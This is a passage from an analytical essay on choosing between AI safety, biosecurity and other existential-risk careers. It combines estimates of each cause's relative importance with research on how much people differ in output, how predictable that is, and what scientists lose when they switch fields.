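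80,000 Hours thinks the best estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experienced forecasters and subject experts estimated the chances of extreme events. The groups' median estimates for human extinction from biological causes ranged from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100. Their medians for a biological catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 were about 1–3%, the same range Cotra gave for existential risk.

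Cotra's figures are therefore high by comparison, though existential risk includes permanent collapse as well as extinction, and the tournament took place before the warning about mirror life. 80,000 Hours adds that there is little evidence anyone can forecast decades ahead, that individual answers differed by orders of magnitude, and that the experts already worked on catastrophic risks, so they may give higher numbers than their colleagues.

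A ratio of AI risk to biological risk is more trustworthy when both estimates come from the same source. Dividing Cotra's 20–30% for AI by the tournament's lowest figure for biology would be misleading, because it would compare one person's worries about AI with other people's scepticism about pathogens. Someone who wants firmer evidence that a pathogen could cause extinction may want the same for AI, and 80,000 Hours concedes that the risk from AI is the more speculative of the two.

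### Nuclear war and climate change

G is harder to estimate for nuclear security and climate change because the most readily available forecasts are of catastrophe, not existential risk. 80,000 Hours cites users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who gave a 10.8% chance that nuclear war would cut the world's population by a tenth by 2100 and a 2.16% chance that climate change would. The existential risks should be well below those figures, because humanity would recover from most such disasters. 80,000 Hours expects that even an all-out nuclear war would leave over half of the world's population alive, and has argued that even 13°C of warming would be unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it could worsen other threats.

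As an illustration, if between 1% and 10% of these catastrophes permanently destroyed humanity's prospects, the existential risk would be about 0.1–1.1% from nuclear war and 0.02–0.2% from climate change. Cotra's 20–30% estimate for AI would then be about 20 to 280 times the nuclear risk and 90 to 1,400 times the climate risk.

For nuclear security, the size of the gap depends on how small the field is. If it had a tenth of AI safety's resources and were equally tractable, G would be between about 2 and 28, so some nuclear specialists would have good reason to stay in the field.

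Climate change comes out very differently. 80,000 Hours puts government and grant funding for it at around $100 billion a year, or 100 times its upper estimate for AI alignment and control. Taken literally, the formula gives a G of 9,000 to 140,000. Nobody should believe that, because most of the $100 billion is meant to reduce ordinary climate damage, not the chance of extinction. But even if only 1% of it counted, G would still be 90 to 1,400. (This covers existential risk only, and there are other good reasons to work on climate change.)

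### All problems, or only the best ones

80,000 Hours gives differences of 10,000-fold on paper and perhaps 1,000-fold in practice across the whole range of social problems, so its figures don't imply that a G between 1 and 10 is too low.

80,000 Hours estimates in its new guide that resources go about 20 times as far among the world's poorest people as among poor people in rich countries, and that choosing the best health programmes perhaps multiplies their effect by another 5. A typical person working on one of the best global health programmes would therefore be about 100 times as effective as one working on a typical American social issue. 80,000 Hours also finds it plausible that work on AI risks is 100 times as effective as work on those programmes, because the risks are existential and receive under 1% as much investment as global health. Together, these estimates would make work on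 AI risks 10,000 times as effective as work on a typical American social issue, but they don't compare AI with pandemics.

When 80,000 Hours compares AI with pandemics, it sees a much smaller gap. In the same guide, it lists loss of control of AI, AI-enabled concentration of power and engineered pandemics as the top three problems and calls them "nearly tied". In its article on pandemics, it guesses that they are somewhat less pressing than threats from advanced AI, but probably not massively so.

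These judgements don't fit well with the "considerable margin" in its 2026 strategy, though that strategy counts some biological risks as AI-related. In any case, "nearly tied" is hard to reconcile with a G of 30, let alone 300.

Benjamin Hilton, then a research analyst at 80,000 Hours, said on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *How to have a positive impact with your career (with Benjamin Hilton)* (2024) that people can gain a great deal by choosing well from all the problems in the world, but gain little by switching between problems on a list of really good ones. He thought that people still differ widely in how well they fit the options on such a list, which is why 80,000 Hours advises choosing from its lists by fit.

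Data on health programmes in poor countries show how much the gap between options depends on which ones are on the starting list. According to 80,000 Hours, the best programmes in one well-known set had about 15,000 times the cost-effectiveness of the worst, 60 times that of the median, and 10 times that of the mean. A donor who had already ruled out everything below the mean would therefore be choosing among programmes that differed by a factor of 10 at most. Part of that difference would be error, because the original analysis overstated the top result, although the best programmes stayed on top after correction.

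Hilton's point holds only if the causes on the list were chosen by the right criteria. A cause counts as an existential risk because of how much could be lost, regardless of how neglected it is, so climate change can appear on a list of existential risks and still be hundreds of times less effective to work on than AI safety. Biosecurity is much closer to AI safety in effectiveness because well-targeted work on engineered pandemics is also scarce and fairly tractable. Even if a climate scientist and a microbiologist had the same relative fit for their own fields, only the microbiologist would have a good case for staying in hers.

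## How much people differ in output, and how much can be predicted

The microbiologist's relative fit can be 4 only if people in the same job differ a good deal in what they achieve. To use that figure in choosing a job, she also has to know roughly where she would rank among them.

Max Daniel of Coefficient Giving and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours reviewed the research on both questions in *How much does performance differ between people?* They describe their review as shallow. It left them slightly less confident that predictable differences in output are often enormous, though they still think this is true in many kinds of expert work.

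### Shares of total output

Daniel and Todd prefer to ask how much of a distribution's total comes from the top 10% or the top 1%. They think it unhelpful to sort distributions into those that are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few cases account for a large share of the total, and those that are not.

| Output in Daniel and Todd's review | Top 10% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' equity in start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator | not given | over 80% |
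| Weeks on the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list | 68% | 46% |
| Citations to papers in *Nature* | 51% | 26% |
| Citations over a scientist's career | 34% | 7.2% |
| Papers over a scientist's career | 24% | 4.0% |
| Medium-complexity jobs, such as cook | 31% | 3.7% |
| Low-complexity jobs, such as mail carrier | 27% | 3.0% |

The two rows for ordinary jobs are almost certainly wrong. If the top 1% of cooks produced 3.7% of the output, they would average 3.7 times the mean. But Daniel and Todd also calculate that a cook at the 99.99th percentile produces only 2.2 times as much as the median cook. Recalculating the top 10%'s share of output from the spreads they list gives about 16% for medium-complexity jobs and 13% for low-complexity ones. Both shares are half of what the table shows, so the table probably includes a mistaken factor of 2.

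In 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?*, Todd repeated the doubled figure, writing that the top 10% of workers in many regular jobs account for around a quarter of all output. A more accurate figure would be about a seventh.

In research, the top 10% produce about half of the output on some measures and a third on others. The 51% in the table covers only citations to papers in one elite journal, among scientists who already have roughly above-average citations of that kind. 80,000 Hours quotes a similar figure from a study of expert performance, in which the most prolific 10% get credit for around half of all contributions and the less productive half of the field for 15%. Over a whole career, the top 10% of scientists receive 34% of citations. The career-long figure is the better guide for someone choosing a career, although it leaves out everyone who gave up science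 early.

### Why output can be so uneven

Modest differences in ability can produce large differences in output when output depends on the product of several abilities. Daniel and Todd cite the physicist William Shockley, who suggested in 1957 that publishing a paper takes eight abilities, including thinking of a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and writing adequately. If these abilities multiply, somebody 25% better than a colleague at all eight would publish about six times as much, because 1.25⁸ is about 6. If the abilities only added up, that person would publish 25% more.

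Few people are better at everything, though. If each of the eight varied independently by, say, 15%, their product would vary by about 42%, which is no more than output varies in a complex ordinary job. The product would vary more if people who are good at one tend to be good at the others, as they do with cognitive tasks in general.

Small differences in people's reliability can also lead to large differences in output when failing at one step ruins a whole project. The economist Michael Kremer called this the O-ring theory, after the small part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. If a project has 20 steps, someone who gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 36% of such projects, and someone who gets each right 99% of the time will complete 82%. With 50 steps, the figures are about 8% and 60%.

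It isn't clear how much real work depends on abilities that multiply. Psychologists have tested whether traits such as intelligence and personality add or multiply in their effect on job performance, and a 2017 meta-analysis that Daniel and Todd cite favours adding. Most of the data come from typical jobs, so the abilities needed to do research or run an organisation might still multiply.

Luck alone can make output very uneven. Lottery winnings are extremely heavy-tailed, even though every ticket has the same chance. In one of Daniel and Todd's examples, performance is intelligence multiplied by luck, where intelligence follows a bell curve and luck is very uneven. Performance is then heavy-tailed, but the performance predicted from intelligence follows a bell curve. Someone 20% above average in intelligence can expect to perform 20% above average.

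Markets and reputations also turn small differences in quality into large differences in sales and citations. A book can sell any number of copies once it is written, and its readers make the author's next book more popular. Almost nobody buys the tenth-best economics textbook, even if it is nearly as good as the best. Several commenters on the review objected that sales and citations therefore exaggerate how much people differ in ability. 80,000 Hours accepts that citations could be heavy-tailed even if scientific ability is not, since researchers may cite whichever paper already has the most citations.

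This is a serious problem for anyone who estimates fit from such data. If two groups are racing to the same result and one publishes a week earlier, that group may get most of the citations, even though the world gets the result only a week sooner. Daniel and Todd deliberately define performance loosely, to include results beyond the performer's control, and impact can be more uneven than ability. For example, every hospital might buy the same test for new pathogens because it is slightly better than the others. Even then, the inventor's contribution is the test's improvement over the second-best one, not its market share.

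### Jobs, journals and physicists

Output varies more in more complex jobs, meaning those where the worker has to process more information. *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) found that the standard deviation of output was about 19% of the mean in low-complexity jobs, 32% in medium-complexity jobs and 48% in high-complexity jobs, such as physician. Output varied considerably more in sales jobs, and most in life insurance sales, where the standard deviation was 110% of the mean according to 80,000 Hours' *How good are the best?* (2012).

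Hunter and colleagues adjusted for measurement error, which inflates differences between workers, and for range restriction, which shrinks them because employers observe only the people they hired. Their figures are good evidence about the overall spread in output but weak evidence about the very best workers. Daniel and Todd think Hunter and colleagues assumed a bell curve by default and dropped that assumption only where it would have implied negative output for some people.

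*The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) disputes the assumption that performance follows a bell curve. It analyzes 198 samples of researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, 633,263 people in all. A power law, which allows for far more extreme cases, fit 186 of the samples better than a bell curve did. The largest group was 490,185 researchers in 54 fields who published in their field's top five journals between January 2000 and June 2009. The top 1% of them produced 10% of the output, and the top 5% produced 26%.

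These researchers had all published at least one article in a top journal, and nearly two-thirds were below the mean, presumably because they had published exactly one. A bell curve has as many people far below the average as far above it, so it was bound to fit badly. Its poor fit doesn't show that output follows a power law, because a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve, can look very similar. Daniel and Todd cite a re-examination of 24 data sets that earlier papers had described as power laws. The power law was clearly the best description of only one.

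Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, argued that the extreme results may have come from the measures O'Boyle and Aguinis used. In basketball, for example, O'Boyle and Aguinis found that 71% of NBA players scored fewer points than the mean. But Daniel and Todd list points per minute on court, which they take from Beck and colleagues, as a light-tailed measure. Better players get more minutes and longer careers, so players' point totals differ more than their skill does.

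O'Boyle and Aguinis tried to rule out the effect of career length by also looking at single teams in single seasons, but playing time differs within a season too. Beck and colleagues' tests aren't decisive either. They compared the bell curve only with an exponential distribution, which isn't heavy-tailed, and Daniel and Todd find this puzzling. A player's total output is a closer measure of personal fit than output per minute, since fit means long-run productivity. But a star produces some of that total in minutes that a teammate would otherwise have played.

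For scientists, Daniel and Todd rely mainly on a 2016 paper in *Science* by Sinatra and colleagues. Its main data cover 2,887 scientists with long careers, selected from a dataset of over 450,000 papers in the Physical Review journals. In Sinatra and colleagues' model, a paper's citations equal its author's ability, which stays constant over a career, multiplied by luck, which varies from paper to paper. A scientist at the 99th percentile of ability can expect 2.9 times as many citations per paper as the median scientist. A paper at the 99th percentile of luck gets 9.4 times as many as one with median luck.

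Luck therefore mostly determines how well any single paper does, but it largely averages out over a career. The 99th percentile is 7.5 times the median for career citations and 3.8 times the median for number of papers. Daniel and Todd say that career citations differ mainly because of ability. That is a little odd, because total citations are the number of papers times the average citations per paper, and by their own figures the number of papers varies more than the citations per paper. Either way, lasting differences between people matter far more to the success of a scientist's career than to the success of a single paper.

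### How well anyone can predict output

80,000 Hours says the best predictors of job performance correlate with it at only about 0.5 to 0.65. At 0.5, a predictor accounts for a quarter of the variation in performance, and at 0.65 for about 42%. The source is a 2016 review by Schmidt and colleagues, who found correlations of 0.65 for tests of general mental ability and 0.58 for employment interviews.

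Those estimates depend heavily on statistical corrections. Employers can compare test scores with performance only for the people they hired, who differ less than all the applicants did, so psychologists adjust the correlation upwards. They disagree about how much to adjust it. Daniel and Todd report that two earlier reviews of broadly the same data put the correlation between mental ability and job performance at 0.51 and 0.22. Personnel psychologists have since lowered their average estimates for many selection methods by 0.1 to 0.2, and structured interviews now rank as the best predictor. A reasonable range for the correlation with a good selection method is therefore about 0.3 to 0.5.

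Single traits are usually weaker predictors than that. Conscientiousness correlates with job performance at about 0.2, according to one meta-analysis that Daniel and Todd cite. Another compared 27 predictors of salary. The best five, which included education, cognitive ability and work experience, had correlations of 0.26 to 0.29.

Output is easier to predict in some unusual fields, such as mathematics. Mathematicians who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad at school published 2.6% more papers and received 4.5% more citations for each extra point they had scored out of 42. A difference of 20 points goes with about 1.7 times as many papers and 2.4 times as many citations. A gold medallist was about a hundred times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten programme.

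Early work predicts later work too, but not reliably. Sinatra and colleagues used scientists' first 20 papers to predict their late-career h-index, a common measure of citations. The prediction was off by more than two standard deviations for about 40% of the scientists who went on to write more than 70 papers. The method is also slow because it counts the citations each paper has received ten years after publication, so estimating a scientist's ability from the first six years of their career takes sixteen years.

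Even the success of inventions is partly predictable. A Canadian programme rates inventions for a fee, and many inventors carry on after a bad rating, so researchers can check how those inventions turn out. Of the inventions with the highest rating, 55% succeeded commercially, compared with none of those with the lowest. The programme can evidently identify hopeless inventions, but these figures do not show whether it can tell a modest success from an enormous one.

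The microbiologist has no validated test for biosecurity research, so she will have to judge her own prospects at least in part. 80,000 Hours sees little reason to trust intuitive assessments or career tests. Most career tests match people to jobs by their interests, and their results correlate weakly or not at all with performance. 80,000 Hours recommends forecasting from one's track record instead. Someone in the top 25% of their graduate class could forecast being in the top half of academics, because roughly the top half of the class goes on to academia. This also corrects for the common mistake of still comparing oneself with classmates who have left the field.

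### A model of predicted output

Suppose that the logarithm of output follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that some predictor, such as a test score or a track record, correlates with it at r. If one person scores Δz standard deviations higher than another on the predictor, her expected log output is rσΔz higher. The predictor misses some of what affects output, but that part is equally uncertain for both people and cancels. So:

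her expected output ÷ the other person's expected output = exp(rσΔz)

The top performers' share of output determines σ. If the top 10% produce a quarter of the total, σ is 0.6. If they produce half, it is 1.28. If the top 1% produce 80%, as with the start-up founders, it is 3.2. Someone at the 99th percentile of a predictor is 2.33 standard deviations above the median. With r at 0.5, her expected output for these three values of σ would be about 2, 4.4 and 40 times that of someone with a median score.

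The figure of 2 for ordinary jobs depends on the doubled share. With Hunter and colleagues' spreads, σ is about 0.2 to 0.45 and the advantage is only 1.2 to 1.7 times. For citations over a scientist's career, σ is about 0.87 and the advantage is 2.8 times.

Personal fit is smaller again, because it compares a person with the average instead of the median. With a predictor score z standard deviations above the median:

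fit = exp(rσz − r²σ²/2)

The table applies both formulas to someone at the 99th percentile of the predictor. All the results are illustrative.

| Kind of output | σ | Compared with a median scorer, r = 0.5 | Fit, r = 0.5 | Fit, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-complexity jobs | 0.19 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| High-complexity jobs | 0.45 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Scientists' career citations | 0.87 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
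| Research where the top 10% produce half | 1.28 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Start-ups | 3.2 | 41 | 11 | 5.9 |

The start-up row is unreliable. In one dataset that Daniel and Todd report, about 75% of founders ended up with nothing, which a log-normal distribution doesn't allow. Equity also depends on winner-takes-all markets, and the value of r is a guess based on ordinary employment. The published correlations are with performance itself rather than its logarithm, which matters little when σ is small but a great deal when it is 3.2.

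The model also assumes that each step up the predictor raises expected output by the same percentage. This assumption fails in Daniel and Todd's example of intelligence multiplied by luck. It holds for the Olympiad results, where each extra point goes with the same percentage increase, but those come from a single discipline. Someone unsure how uneven a field is can average over the possibilities. If σ is equally likely to be 0.45 or 1.28, the expected fit at r = 0.5 is about 2.6. As Daniel and Todd say, this uncertainty is a reason to act partly, but not entirely, as if the field were heavy-tailed.

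These results are lower than some of 80,000 Hours' claims. Todd wrote that in a field such as scientific research, moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could make a person's expected output "several times higher". Scientists at the 90th percentile of career citations have about 1.5 times as many as those at the 80th, and those at the 95th have about twice as many. If the percentiles instead rank people by their scores on a predictor with an r of 0.5, moving from the 80th to the 95th raises expected career citations by about 40%.

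80,000 Hours' old scoring system rated a potential world leader ten times as highly as a reasonable fit. Even with σ at 1.28 and r at 0.5, only about one person in 6,300 would score high enough on the predictor to have a tenfold advantage over the median scorer. However, 80,000 Hours' example of a top 30% who produce twice the average is realistic for research, though not for most ordinary jobs, because it needs a σ of only 0.78, slightly less than the σ for career citations.

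### What AI tools could change

The studies of jobs, journals and physicists use data from 2010 or earlier, so nobody in them worked with today's AI systems. These systems could change both σ and r. If they doubled everyone's productivity, σ would stay the same, because the ratio between any two people would not change.

A tool that takes over the steps where weaker workers fail would narrow the differences in output. In the 20-step example, the more careful worker completes 2.3 times as many projects as the less careful one. If an AI system did ten of the steps perfectly for both, she would complete only 1.5 times as many.

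The differences would widen if the tool did the routine work and left people to choose the problems. A researcher with good judgement could then run many more projects, while one with poor judgement would mostly produce more papers of little use. The value of r might also fall, because employers learn less about a person from a record of careful laboratory work once a machine can do that work.

Both effects could occur within one field. AI tools might make the microbiologist less exceptional at analysing sequencing data and more valuable for knowing which pathogens to look for. She could learn more about this from people doing both jobs now than from the physicists' citations.

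### How rare a fit of 3 is

The microbiologist's fit of 3 in biosecurity was an assumption, and a fit that high is rare under the model. If output in biosecurity research is as uneven as scientists' career citations (σ = 0.87), and her predictor has an r of 0.5, about one person in 330 has an expected fit of 3 or more. With the same r and a σ of 1.28, it would be about one in 50. With a σ of 0.87 and an r of 0.3, it would be about one in 140,000.

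A long track record predicts output better than a test or an interview, so it makes high predictions more common. Sinatra and colleagues' estimates of ability predicted Nobel Prizes much better when they used more years of publications. If a record like hers in the field raised r to 0.7, with σ at 0.87, about one person in 57 would have an expected fit of at least 3. This might apply to her because she already has a reputation among pandemic researchers, but it wouldn't apply to a student with good grades in biology.

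A high fit is harder to reach when the comparison is with people who have already been selected. Suppose biosecurity institutes hire the top 5% of applicants, as ranked by the same predictor, and she is at the 99th percentile of applicants. With a σ of 0.87 and an r of 0.5, her fit would be 2.5 compared with all applicants, but only 1.1 compared with the people the institutes hire, who are nearly as promising as she is. Her expected fit could be close to 3 only if selection were much weaker or she knew something about herself that the employers don't.

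Her fit of 0.75 in AI safety is much less unusual. On the same assumptions about σ and r, and without selection by employers, about a third of people would have an expected fit that low or lower. A fit of 2 in biosecurity and 0.5 in AI safety would also give her a relative fit of 4. About 3.5% of people would have an expected fit of at least 2 in one field, and about 8% would have 0.5 or less in the other. The share of people in both groups depends on how much ability in one cause carries over to another.

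## How much of a person's fit belongs to one cause

A hospital administrator who runs large projects well would probably be as much of an asset to a biosecurity institute as to an AI safety institute. Suppose she would be three times as productive as the average manager in either. Her fit is 3 in both causes, so her relative fit is 3 ÷ 3 = 1, and even a small cause gap determines where she should work.

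Ability that helps equally in both causes cancels in this way, however much of it a person has. The microbiologist's fits of 3 and 0.75 might break down as follows.

| Illustrative breakdown | Biosecurity | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| What is specific to the cause | 2 | 0.5 |
| Fit (the product) | 3 | 0.75 |

If her general ability were twice as high, her fits would be 6 and 1.5, and her relative fit would still be 4. She would do twice as much good in either cause, but would have no more reason to choose biosecurity.

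The specific part consists of knowledge, contacts, credentials and motivation. Her knowledge of how pathogens spread is of little use in AI research, and her contacts are mostly biologists. Her doctorate is only partly specific. It shows that she can finish a long research project, which employers in both causes may value, and that she knows microbiology, which few AI safety employers need. Motivation could favor either cause. If machine learning bores her, she will probably get less done over ten years than an equally talented colleague who enjoys it. But if she is happiest working on whatever she thinks most dangerous, she might be more motivated in AI safety.

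General ability cancels out of a comparison between two fields only if both reward it equally. The model of predicted output gives someone at the 99th percentile of a predictor a fit of 2.5 in a field where output is as uneven as scientists' career citations, and 3.6 in a field where the top 10% produce half of everything. If biosecurity is the first kind of field and AI safety the second, a person at that percentile with no specific advantage in either has a fit for biosecurity of 2.5 ÷ 3.6, or about 0.7, relative to AI safety, so her general ability is a reason to choose AI safety.

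Stronger competition in one cause makes no such difference. If AI safety attracts more capable people, the administrator's fit there is lower because she is compared with better managers. But the average worker in AI safety also does more good, so G is higher by the same factor and the choice between causes is unchanged.

### The spread of relative fit

In the model of predicted output, log fit is rσz minus a constant, where σ is the spread of log output, r the predictor's correlation with it, and z the person's score on the predictor. If σ and r are the same in both causes, the constants cancel, which leaves:

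log relative fit = rσ × (z for biosecurity − z for AI safety)

Now let ρ be the correlation, across people, between predicted fit in one cause and predicted fit in the other. The difference between two scores that each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − ρ)). The standard deviation of log relative fit, s, is therefore:

s = rσ√(2(1 − ρ))

If the general and specific parts of log fit vary independently, ρ is the share of the variation in log fit that comes from the general part. At ρ = 0, knowing a person's prospects in biosecurity doesn't help predict their prospects in AI safety. At ρ = 0.9, people would rank in almost the same order in both causes, and relative fit would vary little from person to person.

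The table uses an r of 0.5 and the σ for career citations, 0.87. All its values are illustrative.

| ρ | s | Relative fit, one standard deviation above the middle | Relative fit, two standard deviations above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 1.85 | 3.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 1.54 | 2.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 1.21 | 1.48 |

Only about one person in 44 is more than two standard deviations above the middle. The microbiologist's relative fit of 4 is 2.3 standard deviations above the middle if ρ is 0, 3.2 if ρ is 0.5, and more than 7 if ρ is 0.9. If ρ were 0.9, there would almost certainly be no one with a relative fit as high as hers.

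Under the same assumptions, few people would be good at one job and bad at the other. If ρ is 0, about one person in 340 would have a predicted fit of at least 2 in biosecurity and 0.5 or less in AI safety. If ρ is 0.5, only about one in 12,000 would, because most people who are promising in one field are at least respectable in the other.

The value of ρ depends on which people are being compared. It is probably high among all graduates, because they differ a great deal in general ability. It should be lower among people with offers from two good institutes, since nearly all of them are able and they differ mainly in what they know. Long training lowers it further, because someone who spends years in a biology laboratory has less time to learn machine learning.

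In a mixed group of established biologists and established AI researchers, ρ might be negative. If ρ is −0.5, s is 0.75, and about one person in 30 would have a relative fit for biosecurity of 4 or more. The microbiologist's figure is therefore believable for a specialist with a decade of experience but hard to believe for a second-year student.

The type of job also matters. The manager of 80,000 Hours' job board argued that fit for a type of role usually doesn't depend on the cause, which amounts to saying that ρ is close to 1 for operations staff and communicators. That seems about right for the hospital administrator. For researchers, studies of scientists who change direction give some idea of how much fit is lost in a switch.

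### What happens to scientists who change direction

*The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) uses millions of papers and patents to examine how researchers fare when they move away from their earlier work. It measures the size of each move by comparing the journals a new paper cites with those its authors cited in earlier papers. The distance is 0 if the mix of journals is identical and 1 if there is no overlap, so someone who had cited only virology journals would score 1 for a paper citing only machine learning conferences.

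They found that the further researchers had moved from their earlier work, the less likely their paper was to be among the most cited in its field that year. The papers closest to their authors' earlier work were about three times as likely to be in that group as the papers furthest from it.

COVID-19 gave scientists in many fields a reason to change topics at the same time. Papers on the disease attracted unusually many citations, but those by scientists who had moved furthest from their earlier work tended to do worse than the others. Both effects could apply to the same paper. This resembles the microbiologist's choice, where the cause gap is like the extra attention COVID-19 papers received and relative fit is like the penalty for moving far from earlier work.

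If the good a researcher does were proportional to their chance of writing a highly cited paper, a threefold penalty would mean a relative fit of about 3 for those who move furthest. That is probably too high, because fit means long-run productivity and the penalty mostly describes a newcomer's early papers. Hill and colleagues compare each paper with the scientist's earlier ones, so a scientist who stays in the new field gradually stops counting as someone who has moved.

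The penalty may also reflect who moves and how journals treat them. The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) on an earlier version of the paper. The reviewer praised the paper's data and breadth but thought it explored the benefits of changing direction too little. The reviewer also suggested that the timing of rewards or changing preferences among journals might explain part of the penalty, and questioned measuring distance by journals instead of fields. Two journals can cover the same subject, so a scientist can appear to have changed subjects when she has only changed which journals she reads.

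An Zeng of Beijing Normal University has similarly found that scientists with narrow research agendas tend to publish steadily and collect more citations. But he says in Physics Today's *The impact of switching research fields* that the mechanism needs further investigation. Some scientists may already have a promising idea in another field when they move, while others decide to move and then look for an idea. The microbiologist is closer to the second group, since her view of the danger, rather than an idea for an experiment, made her consider AI.

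### What it takes to redirect a scientist

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) estimates how much money it takes to make scientists change topic, using data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH lets most applicants propose their own projects but also reserves some money for topics it chooses. A typical competition for the reserved money offers $2–3 million for work on a narrow topic, such as paediatric brain tumours or treatments for opioid abuse.

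Myers compared the aims of each competition with each scientist's earlier publications, using an algorithm that rates two documents as similar if both focus on the same rare topics. He then used data on which scientists applied to infer how much extra money would make up for an unfamiliar subject.

Familiarity mattered much more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times as large an effect on applications as being at the 80th percentile. According to an early abstract of the paper, posted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation requires a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

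One standard deviation is a small move. In the online appendix, Myers imagines a virologist who has tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A close next project would be a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine. One standard deviation further away is a DNA vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus (SIV), also in monkeys, and one further still is a new method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses. On average, it would take the fourfold increase to make up for doing the SIV project instead of the dengue one. All three projects are in virology, and AI safety is much further away than any of them.

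Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimates that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million before changing their work by 30%, which is more than any common NIH grant provides. Scientists who won the targeted grants published more than applicants with equally good proposals who lost, and their papers were closer to what the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

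Those prices don't measure how much worse scientists become when they move, because they also reflect laboratory equipment, habits of thought, social ties and preference. A single piece of equipment routinely costs over $100,000, and a virologist may turn down $1 million because she likes virology. The microbiologist already wants to work on whatever reduces existential risk most, and an AI safety institute would supply her equipment, so much of the price doesn't apply to her. Myers also found that the scientists who pursue targeted grants may be productive enough to more than offset the extra expense, so those willing to move aren't necessarily weaker.

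Neither study measures relative fit between two causes or covers managers, policy staff or communicators. Citations and grant applications are also poor proxies for reductions in existential risk. Myers's scientists stayed within biomedicine, and Hill and colleagues don't follow people through retraining to see how good they eventually become. The studies make it likely that ρ is well below 1 for established researchers, at least in their first years after a move, but they can't distinguish a ρ of 0 from one of 0.5.

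The data also cover scientists who mostly had little help in changing direction. Myers complained in 2019 that virtually no major funder paid scientists simply to change the focus of their laboratories. The Simons Foundation started a fellowship for such moves in 2022, and Physics Today (2024) reports that finding a mentor in the new field and getting money to branch out are both important to a successful switch. A mentor can supply some of the knowledge and contacts that a newcomer lacks. If the microbiologist's junior AI post came with a good supervisor, she could reasonably expect a smaller penalty than the typical scientist in the data.

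### Could most biologists switch?

Simon Skade's view that nearly all longtermists should work on AI is easier to defend the closer ρ is to 1. The forum post argues that even most longtermist biologists should move to AI safety because the field needs a wide range of skills. Besides research, it lists communications, project management, coaching, design, fiction, politics, community building and earning money to give away. It also suggests that biologists could study evolution for clues to how AI systems develop under training.

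A commenter on the post pointed out that several of these jobs can help with AI risk without being AI jobs. The author agreed and defended them as useful ways to reduce that risk. The concession weakens the argument, because such jobs can serve biosecurity too. Someone who earns to give can donate the same amount to either cause, so their relative fit is exactly 1. A novelist could write about an engineered pandemic instead of a rogue AI system. The list shows that most biologists could find something useful to do about AI, but the same reasoning applies to most AI workers and pandemics.

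A wide range of jobs does help a little, because a person can choose the one that suits them best. As an illustration, suppose predicted fit varies independently across types of job within a cause, with rσ at 0.435 as in the earlier table. Someone choosing the best of ten types will typically have a fit about 18% higher than someone choosing the best of five. If AI safety had twice as many types of job as biosecurity, a biologist's relative fit of 4 would fall to about 3.4. The drop would be smaller if people good at one job tended to be good at the others.

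The conclusion therefore depends mostly on G. The post's author thinks that extinction from a biological catastrophe is very unlikely, and told a critic that biosecurity would have to be two or three orders of magnitude more tractable to make up the difference. With a gap that large, the microbiologist should move even if none of her skills transfer perfectly. With a gap of 2, the number of different jobs in AI safety would not be a good enough reason for her to move.

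Critics reply that tractability for a particular person can differ greatly from tractability in general. Someone who has spent fifteen years advising a defence ministry on nuclear weapons may be able to get a dangerous policy changed with a few conversations, but has no comparable access in AI. Their contacts and credentials do not transfer, which can be decisive when G is small.

But the reply has limits too. With r at 0.5, σ at 0.87 and ρ at 0, a relative fit of 100 is more than seven standard deviations above the middle, so ordinary differences in talent and knowledge can't produce it. It would have to come from an unusually influential post, from an inability to do any useful AI job, or from the problem being more tractable for everyone, which should be counted in G. So the critics are right about some people if G is 3, but they would need quite exceptional examples if G were 100.

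Vacancies are a better test of whether skills transfer between causes than a list of possible roles. Ajeya Cotra advised generalists to move from AI safety to biosecurity, which supports the claim that skills transfer widely. Her advice suggests a high ρ for generalist posts, but it doesn't help specialists and isn't in itself an argument for working on AI.

The microbiologist could apply the same test to advertisements for the ten jobs she is most likely to get in each cause, crossing out every requirement that appears in both sets, such as managing a budget or writing clearly. If the remaining biosecurity requirements were experience with sequencing data and contacts in public health, and the remaining AI requirement was published machine learning research, she would have a real advantage specific to biosecurity. If hardly any requirements remained in either set, her relative fit would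 be close to 1, regardless of the subject of her doctorate.

Employers often advertise for more qualifications than they insist on, so she should also apply for a few jobs that she seems underqualified for. She would find out even more from a trial project, which would test whether she can learn the missing skills and whether she enjoys using them.

### The cost of retraining

Personal fit leaves out the time a person spends becoming productive, an omission that is serious only when the career is short. Suppose a biologist needs two years of retraining to do useful work in AI safety and none for biosecurity. If her work can still make a difference for T years, retraining for AI safety takes up 2 ÷ T of that time, so her relative fit for biosecurity must be multiplied by T ÷ (T − 2).

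| Years of useful work left | Share lost to retraining | Multiply relative fit by |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 40% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 67% | 3 |

With 20 years left, a biologist who would eventually be equally good at both jobs should move if G is above 1.1. With three years left, she should stay unless G is above 3. If she is half productive while retraining, she loses one year's worth of work instead of two, and the threshold with three years left falls from 3 to 1.5.

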